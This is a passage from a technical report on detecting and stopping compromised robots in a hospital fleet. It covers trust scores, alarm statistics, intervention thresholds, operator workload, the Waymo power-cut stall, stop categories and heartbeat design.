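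IPEK breaks down when more than about a third of the vehicles collude and falsify their ratings as well as their reports. The attackers can then outnumber honest raters locally, and the credibility test starts to penalise the honest ones. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) addresses this with CREST, a system that builds on IPEK. CREST weights the median by credibility, so attackers need half of the total credibility to control it, rather than half of the raters. Replacing the weighted median with IPEK's plain median raised average false revocations from 1.4 to 4.4 percent.

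CREST revokes a vehicle after its score stays below 0.35 for 100 seconds. Across tests with up to 40 percent attackers, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.875, and its average detection delay was 288 seconds. It wrongly revoked 1.3 percent of honest vehicles on average, 0.3 percent when there were no attackers, and 20.7 percent in the worst case. Attackers who knew the threshold and lied only while their score was safely above it were much harder to catch. With 25 percent attackers, this tactic lowered the F1 score from 0.951 to 0.560 in one comparison. But these attackers had to behave honestly most of the time, and vehicles made no more wrong decisions about hazards than under the ordinary version of the attack.

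CREST also lets a vehicle postpone its decision about a hazard while the evidence is weak. Wrong decisions fell to 4.7 percent, compared with 7.2 percent when the same rule had to decide immediately. A fleet operator could similarly keep a suspect robot under observation until more reports arrive, provided it isn't endangering anyone.

Both systems have run only in simulation, with perfect radio reception and a trusted central authority. A hospital would be a harder setting in some ways. IPEK's credibility test needs at least three raters for a robot, and robot 17 may meet none in a basement corridor. CREST's average delay is more than twice the 120-second detection time assumed earlier for robot 17, and at top speed the robot could travel over 430 metres during that delay. Trust scores are therefore better suited to finding robots that send subtly false reports than to stopping one that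 is visibly misbehaving. They would also be vulnerable to a flaw shared by many robots, like those in the G1, because an intruder who used it to take over 14 of the 40 robots could pass the one-third mark at once.

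## Deciding when to intervene, and who decides

Every detection method sometimes flags a robot that hasn't been compromised. Real compromises are rare, so most alarms in the example hospital will be false even if its detector is very good. An operator who gets an alarm about robot 17 has to weigh the harm an intruder could do against the harm from interrupting a robot that is probably fine.

### How many alarms are real

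The hospital's 40 robots work 800 robot-hours a day between them. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of robot-hours and catches 99 percent of compromises, and that an intruder takes over one robot every two years. Then:

- false alarms per day = 800 × 0.001 = 0.8
- false alarms in two years = 0.8 × 730 = 584
- real alarms in two years = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- chance that an alarm is real = 0.99 ÷ (584 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0017

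So about 1 alarm in 590 is real. The 99 percent is the chance that a compromised robot gets flagged, not the chance that a flagged robot is compromised. Raising it to 100 percent would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise that share to about 1 in 60.

Some kinds of alarm are more reliable than others, so the hospital should repeat this calculation for each kind. An alarm for pharmacy hatch requests made without a mission token might catch only half of all compromises, but uncompromised robots might almost never trigger it. If its false-alarm rate were 0.001 percent per robot-hour, about 1 in 13 of these alarms would be real.

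### The intervention threshold

Let p be the chance that robot 17 is compromised, C the cost of a needless intervention, and L the loss that intervening would prevent. If the operator intervenes, the expected cost is (1 − p)C, because the intervention is needless only if the robot is sound. If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is pL. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C

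which gives a threshold of

p* = C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose an intruder could do $500,000 of harm. Pausing robot 17 for ten minutes costs $50, so a pause is worthwhile once p, the probability that the robot is compromised, exceeds 50 ÷ 500,050, or 0.0001. A full revocation costs $5,000, because staff have to fetch the robot, inspect it and give it a new identity. Its threshold is 5,000 ÷ 505,000, or 0.0099. A single ordinary alarm puts p at 0.0017, which justifies a pause but not a revocation.

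At that probability, any action that prevents the whole loss is worth taking if it costs less than about $850. One option between a pause and a full revocation is to suspend only robot 17's permission for the pharmacy hatch. This might cost $200 in rearranged deliveries, and would be justified even if it prevented only half the loss.

More evidence can justify revocation. The operator can update the odds of a compromise by multiplying them by a ratio:

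new odds = old odds × (share of compromised robots that show the evidence ÷ share of sound robots that show it)

After one alarm, the odds that robot 17 is compromised are 0.99 to 584, or about 0.0017. Revocation requires odds of at least C ÷ L, which is 0.01, so the operator needs further evidence that is about six times as common among compromised robots as among sound ones. Suppose staff inspect the robot by comparing its reports with the lift logs and running a software check. If 90 percent of compromised robots fail this inspection but only 5 percent of sound ones do, a failure multiplies the odds by 18 and raises p to about 3 percent, which is enough to revoke.

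The table compares three policies over two years, counting the cost of needless interventions and the expected loss from compromises that nobody stops.

| Response to an alarm | Needless interventions | Loss not prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Pause, inspect, and revoke if the robot fails | $175,200 | $54,500 | $229,700 |
| Revoke at once | $2,920,000 | $5,000 | $2,925,000 |

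Revoking at every alarm would cost nearly six times as much as ignoring every alarm. Under the middle policy, most of the cost comes from the about 29 uncompromised robots that fail the inspection. Reducing the inspection's error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would save another $116,800, so a hospital may gain more from a better inspection than from a more sensitive alarm.

### When the assumptions fail

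The threshold assumes that the intervention prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the threshold becomes C ÷ (C + eL). Pausing a robot may prevent very little unless staff inspect it during the pause, because an intruder who still has control when it restarts can carry on.

The rate of real compromises is the least certain input, since most hospitals will never have recorded one. The case for pausing depends little on this rate. With the other figures unchanged, pausing at every alarm would break even if a real compromise happened only once in about 34 years. The case against immediate revocation depends more on L, the possible loss. If L were above about $3 million, one alarm would justify revoking permissions. Harm to a patient is hard to put a dollar figure on, so the hospital's managers should set L in advance and not leave it to the operator on duty.

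The cost of a pause also varies. If robot 17 is carrying an urgent blood sample and a delay would cost $5,000, the threshold for a pause is the same as for a revocation, and a single alarm no longer justifies pausing the robot. The operator might instead let it finish that delivery with a member of staff walking beside it.

Alarms may not be independent either. A faulty Wi-Fi access point could set off alarms for 20 robots at once, and pausing them all could cost far more than 20 times the $50 for pausing one, because the hospital would run out of spares. The alarms would also be weaker evidence of a compromise, since one fault could explain them all. But an intruder exploiting a shared flaw could cause the same burst of alarms, so the operator can't dismiss it as a network problem without checking.

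An intruder could also cause false alarms to halt deliveries or to teach staff to ignore the detector. The false-alarm rate measured in quiet months would then be misleading.

### Whether stopping can still work

A correct decision is useless if it comes too late to prevent the harm. Supervisory control theory studies this problem by describing a system as a set of states and the events that move it between them. Events that a supervisor can disable, such as a gate opening, are called controllable. It can't disable others, such as a heavy robot rolling down a slope.

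*Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems* (Carvalho, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applies this to attacks. The attacker may enable an action that the supervisor has disabled, erase genuine sensor readings or insert false ones. Once it is certain that an attack has happened, the defence permanently disables every controllable action.

The defence works if the system has a property called safe controllability. Take any attack, and any sequence of events after it that ends in an unsafe state. It must be possible to split that sequence into two parts, so that:

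- by the end of the first part, the detector is certain that there has been an attack
- the second part contains at least one event that the supervisor can still disable

Carvalho and colleagues prove that, in their model of attack and defence, the system cannot reach an unsafe state if and only if this condition holds for every attack and every such sequence.

Suppose robot 17 is waiting at a gate above a steep ramp, with a waiting room at the bottom. The supervisor keeps the gate shut. An intruder who controls the gate's motor opens the gate, the robot goes through, and its load carries it down the ramp into the waiting room. The detector recognises the attack as soon as the gate opens, but the only event left is the robot's roll down the ramp, which nobody can prevent. The system therefore fails the test even though detection was immediate. Carvalho and colleagues give an abstract example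 with the same structure, in which the detector recognises the attack one step before the unsafe state and the last step is uncontrollable.

A second gate halfway down the ramp would fix this, because the supervisor could keep it closed. Its motor must be one that the attacker can't command, since in the theory anything the attacker can enable counts as uncontrollable. For the same reason, the hospital shouldn't count on brakes that robot 17's own computer can release.

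An engineer can run this test on a model of the building before installing any robots. The test only needs to consider an attacker who attacks at every opportunity, because a system that is safe against that attacker is also safe against a more selective one. One version of the test runs in polynomial time in the number of states. Another can take exponential time, but it also produces a detector that can run during operation.

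The theory has two important limits for a hospital. It models the order of events but not the time between them, so a long braking distance has to be represented as a separate event. It also allows intervention only when a compromise is certain, while only one in 590 ordinary alarms about robot 17 is real. Waiting for certainty may use up the last chance to intervene, which is a good reason to pause a robot on weak evidence in places such as the top of a ramp. *Dealing with sensor and actuator deception attacks in supervisory control* takes another approach, designing a supervisor that keeps the system safe even while an attacker is altering its readings and commands, without having to wait for an alarm.

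### How many robots one person can supervise

The usual estimate is called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can control effectively. It depends on two times. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) defines neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a set level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the performance back up. The idea of measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time appears in Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. The formula is:

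fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

To estimate how many robots one operator can handle, divide neglect time (how long a robot runs unattended) by interaction time (how long the operator spends on each request), then add 1. The division gives the number of other robots the operator can help while one runs unattended, and the added 1 counts that robot. If the hospital's robots run for 78 minutes between requests and each request takes two minutes, one operator can handle 78 ÷ 2 + 1 = 40 robots, which is the whole fleet.

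That operator has no spare time, so if inspecting robot 17 takes 20 minutes, about ten other robots will need help in the meantime and the operator will never clear the backlog. If a network fault makes every robot ask for help twice as often and each request takes twice as long, fan-out falls from 40 to about 10. The hospital should therefore have enough operators on shift to handle such a fault, or at least have someone to call when one occurs.

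Fan-out was a measure for ordinary work, and it fits emergencies poorly. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that it assumes ideal conditions, with the operator attending to one robot at a time and no false alarms. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, report a more accurate model than earlier ones. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use activity time, the time a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. But a robot that can work alone for an hour shouldn't necessarily go unwatched that long. A compromised robot may deliver linen perfectly while copying data, so its performance gives the operator no reason to check it.

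In *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets*, Dahiya (2023) studied 39 people as they monitored four or nine simulated robots. Their performance depended mainly on the number of robots and little on interruptions, but interruptions unrelated to the robots made the work feel significantly harder. A hospital could act on this cheaply by not asking the fleet operator to also answer the general switchboard.

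Software can help by choosing which robots to show the operator. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes Fleet-DAgger, a method that directs attention to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. The method assumes that people can switch between robots instantly, which they can't. The survey also cites work showing that supervising more robots can reduce a person's awareness of the situation, and that more automation may encourage complacency. *Attune* (2026) found that gaze patterns varied among people supervising several robots, so a screen that suits one operator may suit another less well.

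Complacency is a serious risk because real alarms are rare. Operators can easily handle 0.8 false alarms a day, but one who covers a quarter of the fleet's working hours would see about 146 of them in two years and have only a one in four chance of being on duty for the real compromise. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.8 percent of the time. People who watch for rare events generally miss more of them over time, and repeated false alarms tend to slow their responses. There is less evidence from robot fleets, because an experiment lasting an hour or two can't reproduce months of false alarms.

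### When people choose to step in

Experience affects when people intervene and whether it helps. For *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 27 people to supervise one simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each of four scenarios the robot ran into trouble, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once, by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened, and the researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

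The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The robot did not explore significantly more of the tunnels when novices intervened than when it was left alone, but it did when the other two groups intervened. In one scenario, the robot did better by itself than with human help.

Novices also reported high confidence, averaging 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the intermediate group. Only 19 people answered the confidence question. Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help, and this preference was strongest among novices.

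These results are useful, but only five participants were experienced, and no one had to watch a fleet. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four, which could exaggerate the statistical significance. The robots were stuck rather than under attack, and waiting helps with a stuck robot but gives an intruder more time. An intruder also has no reason to make a compromised robot ask for help, so an operator who waits for a request may never intervene. For alarms about a possible intruder, the hospital should give operators a written rule for when to pause a robot rather than rely on their sense of when it looks wrong.

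### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and showed what can happen when many robots need a person's answer at once. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

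Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Over the whole period it logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Not all of these stops involved dark traffic lights, and in more than 96 percent the car later drove on by itself. The cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

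The remaining cases caused considerable trouble, by the city's account. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The city cautions that its records are incomplete and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

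Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension prevented new trips but didn't clear the cars already in the road. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo's own roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car, while the city documented at least four. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car separately.

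Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert quoted in Fortune (2025), called the stall an "operational management failure" and said it didn't appear to be a fault in the cars' software. That seems right. Each request was a reasonable precaution for one car, but hundreds of cars sent the same request for the same reason. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers are on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each, close to the hospital's 40 robots to one operator. They answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously. If all 40 hospital robots requested help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last robot would wait 20 minutes.

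Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests. Waymo can also mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. This is a good fix because one decision about the area replaces hundreds of separate answers. The hospital could similarly let its operator mark a ward's Wi-Fi as faulty, so that the fleet manager groups the resulting alarms.

The company also responded earlier when heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 am. The smaller fleet meant fewer cars could get stuck, but several still did and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) describes in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

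People outside the control room also need a way to reach the operator. KQED reports that, from July 2026, a California law required driverless car companies to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. A nurse who sees robot 17 heading for a patient needs an equally quick line, separate from the queue of alarms.

### Who should decide

The fleet manager could act on alarms automatically, ask the operator for approval, or act automatically and let the operator cancel the action.

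| Arrangement | If nobody answers | Main danger | Example of a suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | The action goes ahead | One fault stops many sound robots | Pausing one robot |
| Human approval | Nothing changes | The robot carries on while the request waits | Revoking an identity |
| Automatic action with a human veto | The action goes ahead | The operator cancels a justified action out of habit | Suspending one permission |

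The default when nobody answers a request for approval matters most in an emergency. The San Francisco cars needed approval to move, so they stood in the road until someone answered. If the hospital requires approval to stop a robot, a possible intruder stays in control of a moving robot while the request waits. At 1.5 m/s, robot 17 could travel 45 metres while the operator spends 30 seconds deciding, and 900 metres if the request sits in a queue for ten minutes.

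Pausing one robot should usually be automatic, because it disrupts little, is easy to undo and can be justified by a single alarm. In the earlier exposure-time example, automatic pausing would remove the 30-second decision and cut the time to stop robot 17 from 153 seconds to 123. The hospital would need exceptions for robots with urgent cargo and for places where a stationary robot is a hazard, such as a lift doorway. It would have to decide separately how a robot should stop in those places.

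Revoking an identity should normally need approval, because it costs a hundred times as much as a pause in the example and staff can't reverse it with a click. With fewer than one alarm a day, asking a person adds little work. While robot 17 is paused, waiting a few minutes for a decision adds little physical danger, although an intruder with a copied key can still use that key. If the evidence is strong and no operator is available, a reasonable middle option is for the fleet manager to warn operators that it will revoke the certificate in five minutes unless someone objects.

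The fleet manager can give the operator a veto either by acting at once and letting the operator undo the action, or by announcing the action and waiting for an objection. Robot 17 could travel 15 metres during a ten-second wait, so acting first suits anything urgent and reversible. To discourage habitual vetoes, the screen should show the evidence and require an inspection result before it lets the operator release the robot.

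Approval also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Waymo's cars can reject advice from remote workers, which could protect passengers from a worker's mistake. Every company in a 2026 inquiry by Senator Markey's office claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the inquiry's findings cite a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this. In a compromised robot, the intruder would use this ability to refuse, so robot 17 must obey an order to stop, though it can still treat a request to drive on as advice.

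Automatic pauses need a limit, or one faulty access point could halt all the hospital's robots. For example, the fleet manager might pause up to three robots by itself and then call the operator and a second member of staff. But an intruder who took over 14 robots at once would then keep 11 moving until someone responded. The operator should therefore be able to pause a whole floor, or every robot of one model, with a single command. Some hospitals may want several people to approve a halt of the entire fleet, but any delay this adds counts towards the exposure time. The limit should never apply to a robot's own safety controller, which has to stop the robot when a person is in its way, however many others have already stopped.

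## Stopping the robot safely

Once someone decides to stop robot 17, it has to come to rest where it does no harm. Cutting motor power works well for a robot in a wide corridor, but it would make a drone fall. The hospital should therefore choose a safe state, the condition in which a robot endangers people least, in advance for each kind of robot and each part of the building. An intruder on the robot's computer must not be able to keep the robot from reaching its safe state.

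### Five ways to intervene

The table lists the options from the mildest to the most forceful.

| Option | What the robot does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit speed | Keeps working, but more slowly | A new speed limit |
| Pause | Stops where it is and keeps its order | A resume command |
| Finish and park | Completes the delivery, then drives to a parking place | A new order |
| Controlled stop | Brakes with its motors, then loses motor power | A reset |
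| Power cut | Loses motor power at once | A reset |

Limiting speed is more useful than it looks, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

If robot 17 brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 1.125 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s but only 0.125 metres from 0.5 m/s. Slowing the robot is a reasonable response to weak evidence of a compromise, as long as something other than its main computer enforces the limit. A safety controller can measure wheel speed and cut the power if the robot goes too fast.

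A pause stops the robot without cancelling its work. Under the VDA specification, the robot can stop before reaching the next point on its route. It also suspends any action that can be paused, but other actions continue, so it might still finish lowering a load.

Letting the robot finish its delivery and then park disrupts the hospital least, but it keeps the robot moving the longest, and a compromised robot may never go to the parking place. This option suits the other 39 robots better. If they share a flaw found in robot 17, the fleet manager could let them finish their deliveries and then park them until the maker supplies a fix.

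### Stop categories

The last two options correspond to categories in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately, which Schneider Electric calls an uncontrolled stop. A category 1 stop is controlled. The motors stay powered while they slow the machine, and lose power once it has stopped. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

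After a category 0 stop, a wheeled robot may coast unless it has mechanical brakes. Designers often use brakes that electricity holds open and a spring clamps shut when power is lost. But sudden braking can tip a tall robot or spill its load, which is a reason to use category 1 for ordinary stops.

A category 1 stop is vulnerable if an intruder can command the motors while they are supposed to be slowing down. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches this category to a drive function called SS1-t, in which a timer removes the motors' torque after a set delay. Robot 17 needs 1.5 seconds to brake from top speed, so its owner might set the timer to two seconds. If an intruder kept the motors at full speed during that delay, the robot would travel three metres. If the mechanical brakes then slowed it at 1 m/s², it would travel 4.1 metres in total, instead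 of the 1.1 metres it would need if it started braking immediately.

If a robot may be compromised, its owner could avoid this by using a category 0 stop, or a drive that monitors deceleration and removes torque early if the speed doesn't fall.

Category 2 is for machines that need power to stay safe, such as a two-legged robot that might fall over without it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, allows such a stop for operational reasons if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A Category 2 stop is a poor final state for a compromised wheeled robot, because the intruder may be able to drive it away.

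### What an emergency stop must do

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually known as ISO 13850, sets the rules for emergency stops and allows only stop categories 0 and 1. A person must be able to trigger the stop at any time with a single action. The stop must override every other function without impairing protective functions, such as the release of trapped people. It stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and no start command may work before then. The reset permits a restart but must not cause one. The machine's instructions must also require an inspection before the reset.

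An ordinary pause button may not meet these rules. Under the VDA specification, an owner can configure a button on the robot to pause it, but a resume command sent over the network may then restart it. VDA warns that the robot can't verify who sent such a command. If the pharmacist pressed this kind of button on robot 17, an intruder on the network might be able to restart the robot.

ISO 13850 also requires the button to be designed so that people can press it without first considering the consequences. A nurse who sees robot 17 heading for a patient shouldn't have to wonder whether the button will also strand another robot in a lift.

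Each button has what ISO calls a span of control, meaning the equipment it stops. This is normally a whole machine, but it can be part of one or a group, and people must be able to tell at the button what it will stop. The designer must also consider which area is visible from the button. In the hospital, the red button on robot 17 should stop only that robot, and a button on a ward's wall could stop every robot on that ward. A wall button that stopped all 40 robots would affect some that nobody near the button could see.

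The standard treats emergency stops as an addition to other safeguards. This is right for a fleet, because a button helps only if someone is close enough to notice the danger and press it. The 2015 edition is still current, although ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

### Where standing still is dangerous

For some robots, and in some places, stopping immediately creates a new hazard.

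| Situation | Danger | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Drone in flight | It falls | Land at the nearest clear spot |
| Car in a road junction | It blocks traffic, including ambulances | Clear the junction, then pull over |
| Robot in a fire door | The door can't close against smoke | Move out of the doorway, then stop |
| Robot in a lift doorway | The lift is out of service | Move clear of the doors, then stop |
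| Robot on a ramp | It may roll away | Apply mechanical brakes |
| Two-legged robot standing up | It may fall on someone | Sit or kneel, then cut the power |

Stalled driverless cars caused the junction problem during the San Francisco power cut.

A fleet manager can prevent many of these situations through its ordinary route planning. It can avoid releasing any stretch of route that ends inside a doorway, and release the stretch through a fire door only when there is room for the robot on the far side. A sound robot that loses contact will then stop on one side of the door or the other. The planner should leave room for the robot's whole length, since a position report usually gives a single point on the robot.

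An immediate stop can leave a robot halfway through a doorway. If a person presses the red button, the robot should stop even in a fire door, because that person may have seen something the software can't detect. Staff then need a way to release the brakes and push the robot clear without restoring motor power. When a stop is automatic, nobody may be nearby to do this, so it's usually better for the robot to move out of the doorway first, but a compromised main computer can't be trusted to drive it even that far.

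### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, addresses this problem with two controllers. A complex controller drives the robot in normal use. A much simpler fallback can perform only a few manoeuvres, such as braking in a straight line, and is small enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A decision module monitors the robot and switches control to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the robot safe.

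Engineers first work out the recoverable states, the combinations of position and speed from which the fallback can still bring the robot to safety. The decision module leaves the complex controller in charge only if the robot is certain to be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever that controller does in between.

Suppose robot 17 is approaching a staircase and the module checks its position ten times a second. In the worst case, the robot drives towards the stairs at top speed until the next check and then has to brake:

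distance needed = 1.5 × 0.1 + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1) = 1.275 m

The fallback must therefore take over before the robot gets closer than 1.275 metres. That could interfere with deliveries near the stairs. If the safety controller limits the robot to 0.3 m/s in that area, the distance needed falls to 0.075 metres, and the robot can make those deliveries. A practical design would add a margin for sensor errors and brake response time.

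In a fire door, the robot's fallback could be to creep forward at 0.3 m/s until its back was clear. If that took 1.5 metres, the robot would keep moving for five seconds longer than with an immediate stop. It would still have to stop if its scanner detected someone in the way.

Simplex was originally designed to protect against errors in complex software, and an intruder is a harder problem. The decision module, the fallback and the switch that connects them to the motors all need to be on hardware that the main computer can't reprogram. They also need a separate source for the robot's position, because an intruder who controlled the main computer could report that robot 17 was in a corridor when it was in a fire door. One solution is to put a marker in the floor at each doorway and connect the marker's reader directly to the safety controller.

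A cautious decision module also reduces a robot's autonomy, because it will sometimes take over when the robot was about to slow down by itself. Adding more fallback manoeuvres could reduce these interruptions, but each one makes the fallback harder to verify. For the hospital, braking and creeping out of a doorway are probably enough. False sensor readings remain a weakness, since a fallback that relies on a spoofed laser scanner can make the same mistake as the main controller.

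### Sending the stop command

The fleet manager's usual channel is useful for stopping uncompromised robots. The current version of the VDA 5050 specification is 3.0.0, dated March 2026, which VDA (2026) announced on 20 April. It has no safety-rated stop and excludes safety requirements and cybersecurity measures from its scope. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which leads the specification's technical development, explains in *What is the VDA 5050?* that robots must meet local safety standards separately.

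Its predefined commands include pausing, cancelling an order, hibernating and shutting down, but not an emergency stop. Shutdown works only on an idle robot, so it can't halt a moving one. Hibernation halts the robot and clears its order. The robot then stays connected but responds only to the command to wake up, which could help keep a robot suspected of being compromised out of service, as long as it still follows commands.

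The specification uses best-effort delivery, so a pause command can be lost in transit. The fleet manager can safely repeat the command until the robot reports that it has stopped, because pausing a paused robot changes nothing. On a network that loses 1 percent of messages, three copies would all be lost only once in a million attempts if losses were independent.

Repeating the stop command doesn't help if an intruder controls the computer that receives it. The intruder can discard every copy and report that robot 17 has paused while it keeps moving. A stop command for a compromised robot should go to a separate radio receiver wired to the safety controller, which cuts motor power itself. The main computer can receive a copy of the signal for its records, as long as it can't block or change the original.

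Putting the safety controller on separate hardware is not enough if an intruder can rewrite its program over the robot's own network, as on the MiR-100. The hospital should check that the robot's main computer cannot reprogram it this way.

Manufacturers sell wireless emergency stops as handheld or fixed transmitters, and a European standard, EN 62745, covers wireless machine controls in general. The transmitter usually sends a coded signal continuously, and the robot stops when someone presses the button or the signal disappears. A dead transmitter battery therefore stops the robot instead of silently disabling the button. But a working robot will also stop if it drives out of range, which could happen often in a large hospital with only a few transmitters.

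### Heartbeats

Heartbeats apply the same principle to the whole fleet. The fleet manager sends each robot regular heartbeats, and the robot's safety controller stops it when a certain number fail to arrive. The operator can stop robot 17 by having the fleet manager withhold its heartbeats, so the stop doesn't depend on a particular message getting through.

The VDA specification doesn't provide these heartbeats. Its message broker can notify the fleet manager that a robot has disconnected, but the robot would still drive to the end of its released stretch, which would take about 13 seconds at top speed if 20 metres remained. The hospital would have to add heartbeats through a separate system, and that system would need to sign and number each one so that an intruder couldn't keep the robot moving by replaying recorded heartbeats.

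The main design choice is how many beats a robot may miss before it stops. Suppose the 40 robots each receive ten beats a second for 20 hours a day, and that the network loses 1 percent of beats independently:

- beats per day = 40 × 10 × 72,000 = 28.8 million
- false stops per day ≈ 28.8 million × 0.01ᵏ, where k is the number of consecutive missed beats that triggers a stop

The table also shows how far a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels before it starts braking, and its total stopping distance, which includes 1.125 metres of braking.

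| Missed beats | False stops in the fleet | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 2,880 a day | 0.30 m | 1.425 m |
| 3 | About 29 a day | 0.45 m | 1.575 m |
| 4 | About 2 a week | 0.60 m | 1.725 m |
| 5 | About 1 a year | 0.75 m | 1.875 m |

Waiting for five missed beats instead of two adds only 0.45 metres and prevents nearly all the false stops. If each false stop wasted ten seconds, the fleet would lose eight robot-hours a day under the two-beat rule. The robot's safety controller should keep stopping for people in its path, so the extra distance adds little danger if the robot is working properly.

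A robot that loses its connection can often restart by itself when the heartbeat signal returns. The Machinery Regulation permits this for machines in automatic mode if it doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. ISO 13850 still requires a deliberate reset after an emergency stop.

### When losses come in bursts

Wireless losses are rarely independent. A robot may pass behind a metal door or switch between Wi-Fi access points, and lose many beats in a row. A simple way to model this is to let q be the chance that a lost beat is followed by another lost beat. With N beats a day and an overall loss rate of p:

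false stops per day = N × p × (1 − q) × qᵏ⁻¹

Here N × p is the number of lost beats, 1 − q is the share of them that begin a burst, and qᵏ⁻¹ is the chance that a burst lasts at least k beats.

If the overall loss rate is still 1 percent but q is 0.5, stopping after five missed beats causes about 9,000 false stops a day instead of one a year. Raising the limit to 27 missed beats brings false stops back below one a year, but Robot 17 would then travel 4.05 metres before it started braking, and about 5.2 metres in total. Both networks lose the same share of messages, so the average loss rate is a poor basis for choosing the limit. The hospital should drive robots along their real routes and record how long the gaps last, including during busy periods.

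A staged response avoids much of the extra distance. Suppose the robot slows to 0.5 m/s after five missed beats and stops after 27. It travels 0.75 metres before slowing, one metre while slowing, 0.6 metres at the lower speed and 0.125 metres while stopping. The total is about 2.5 metres, less than half the distance without the slowdown. Each robot would begin to slow about 11 times an hour, usually for a fraction of a second, which seems tolerable.

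A faulty access point could halt every robot on a ward, and someone with a radio jammer could do it on purpose. Allowing more missed beats won't keep the robots moving through a long outage. A second radio link on a different frequency helps, because a robot then needs to stop only when both links go silent. A standby server can keep sending beats while the fleet manager restarts. When the operator withdraws robot 17's beats, both servers must stop sending them, or the standby will keep a compromised robot moving.

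Heartbeats can also carry notices of revoked credentials. Heartbeats can't stop a robot if the intruder has altered its safety controller, so the hospital still needs other ways to contain it.

### What the Machinery Regulation allows

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave that date in August, after the EU had changed its rules on AI. Under those changes, the requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move into the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. CEMA, the European farm machinery association, and other industry groups asked for a delay in their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026). The regulation's consolidated text of May 2026 sets no later date for the cybersecurity provisions.

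Under the regulation, a remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to safety. The system may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational.

This rule is sensible for starting or moving a robot. But read literally, it also covers stopping, so an intruder who disabled a camera could prevent the operator from stopping the robot remotely. A better design would stop the robot automatically when the operator loses the view. That would fit the regulation's ban on operating without an active supervisory function. A separate emergency stop would also let people nearby stop the robot.

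Official guidance may settle how to read the condition, though it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that an expert group approved the first chapters of the official guidance, including one on cybersecurity, on 5 November 2026. The notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished.

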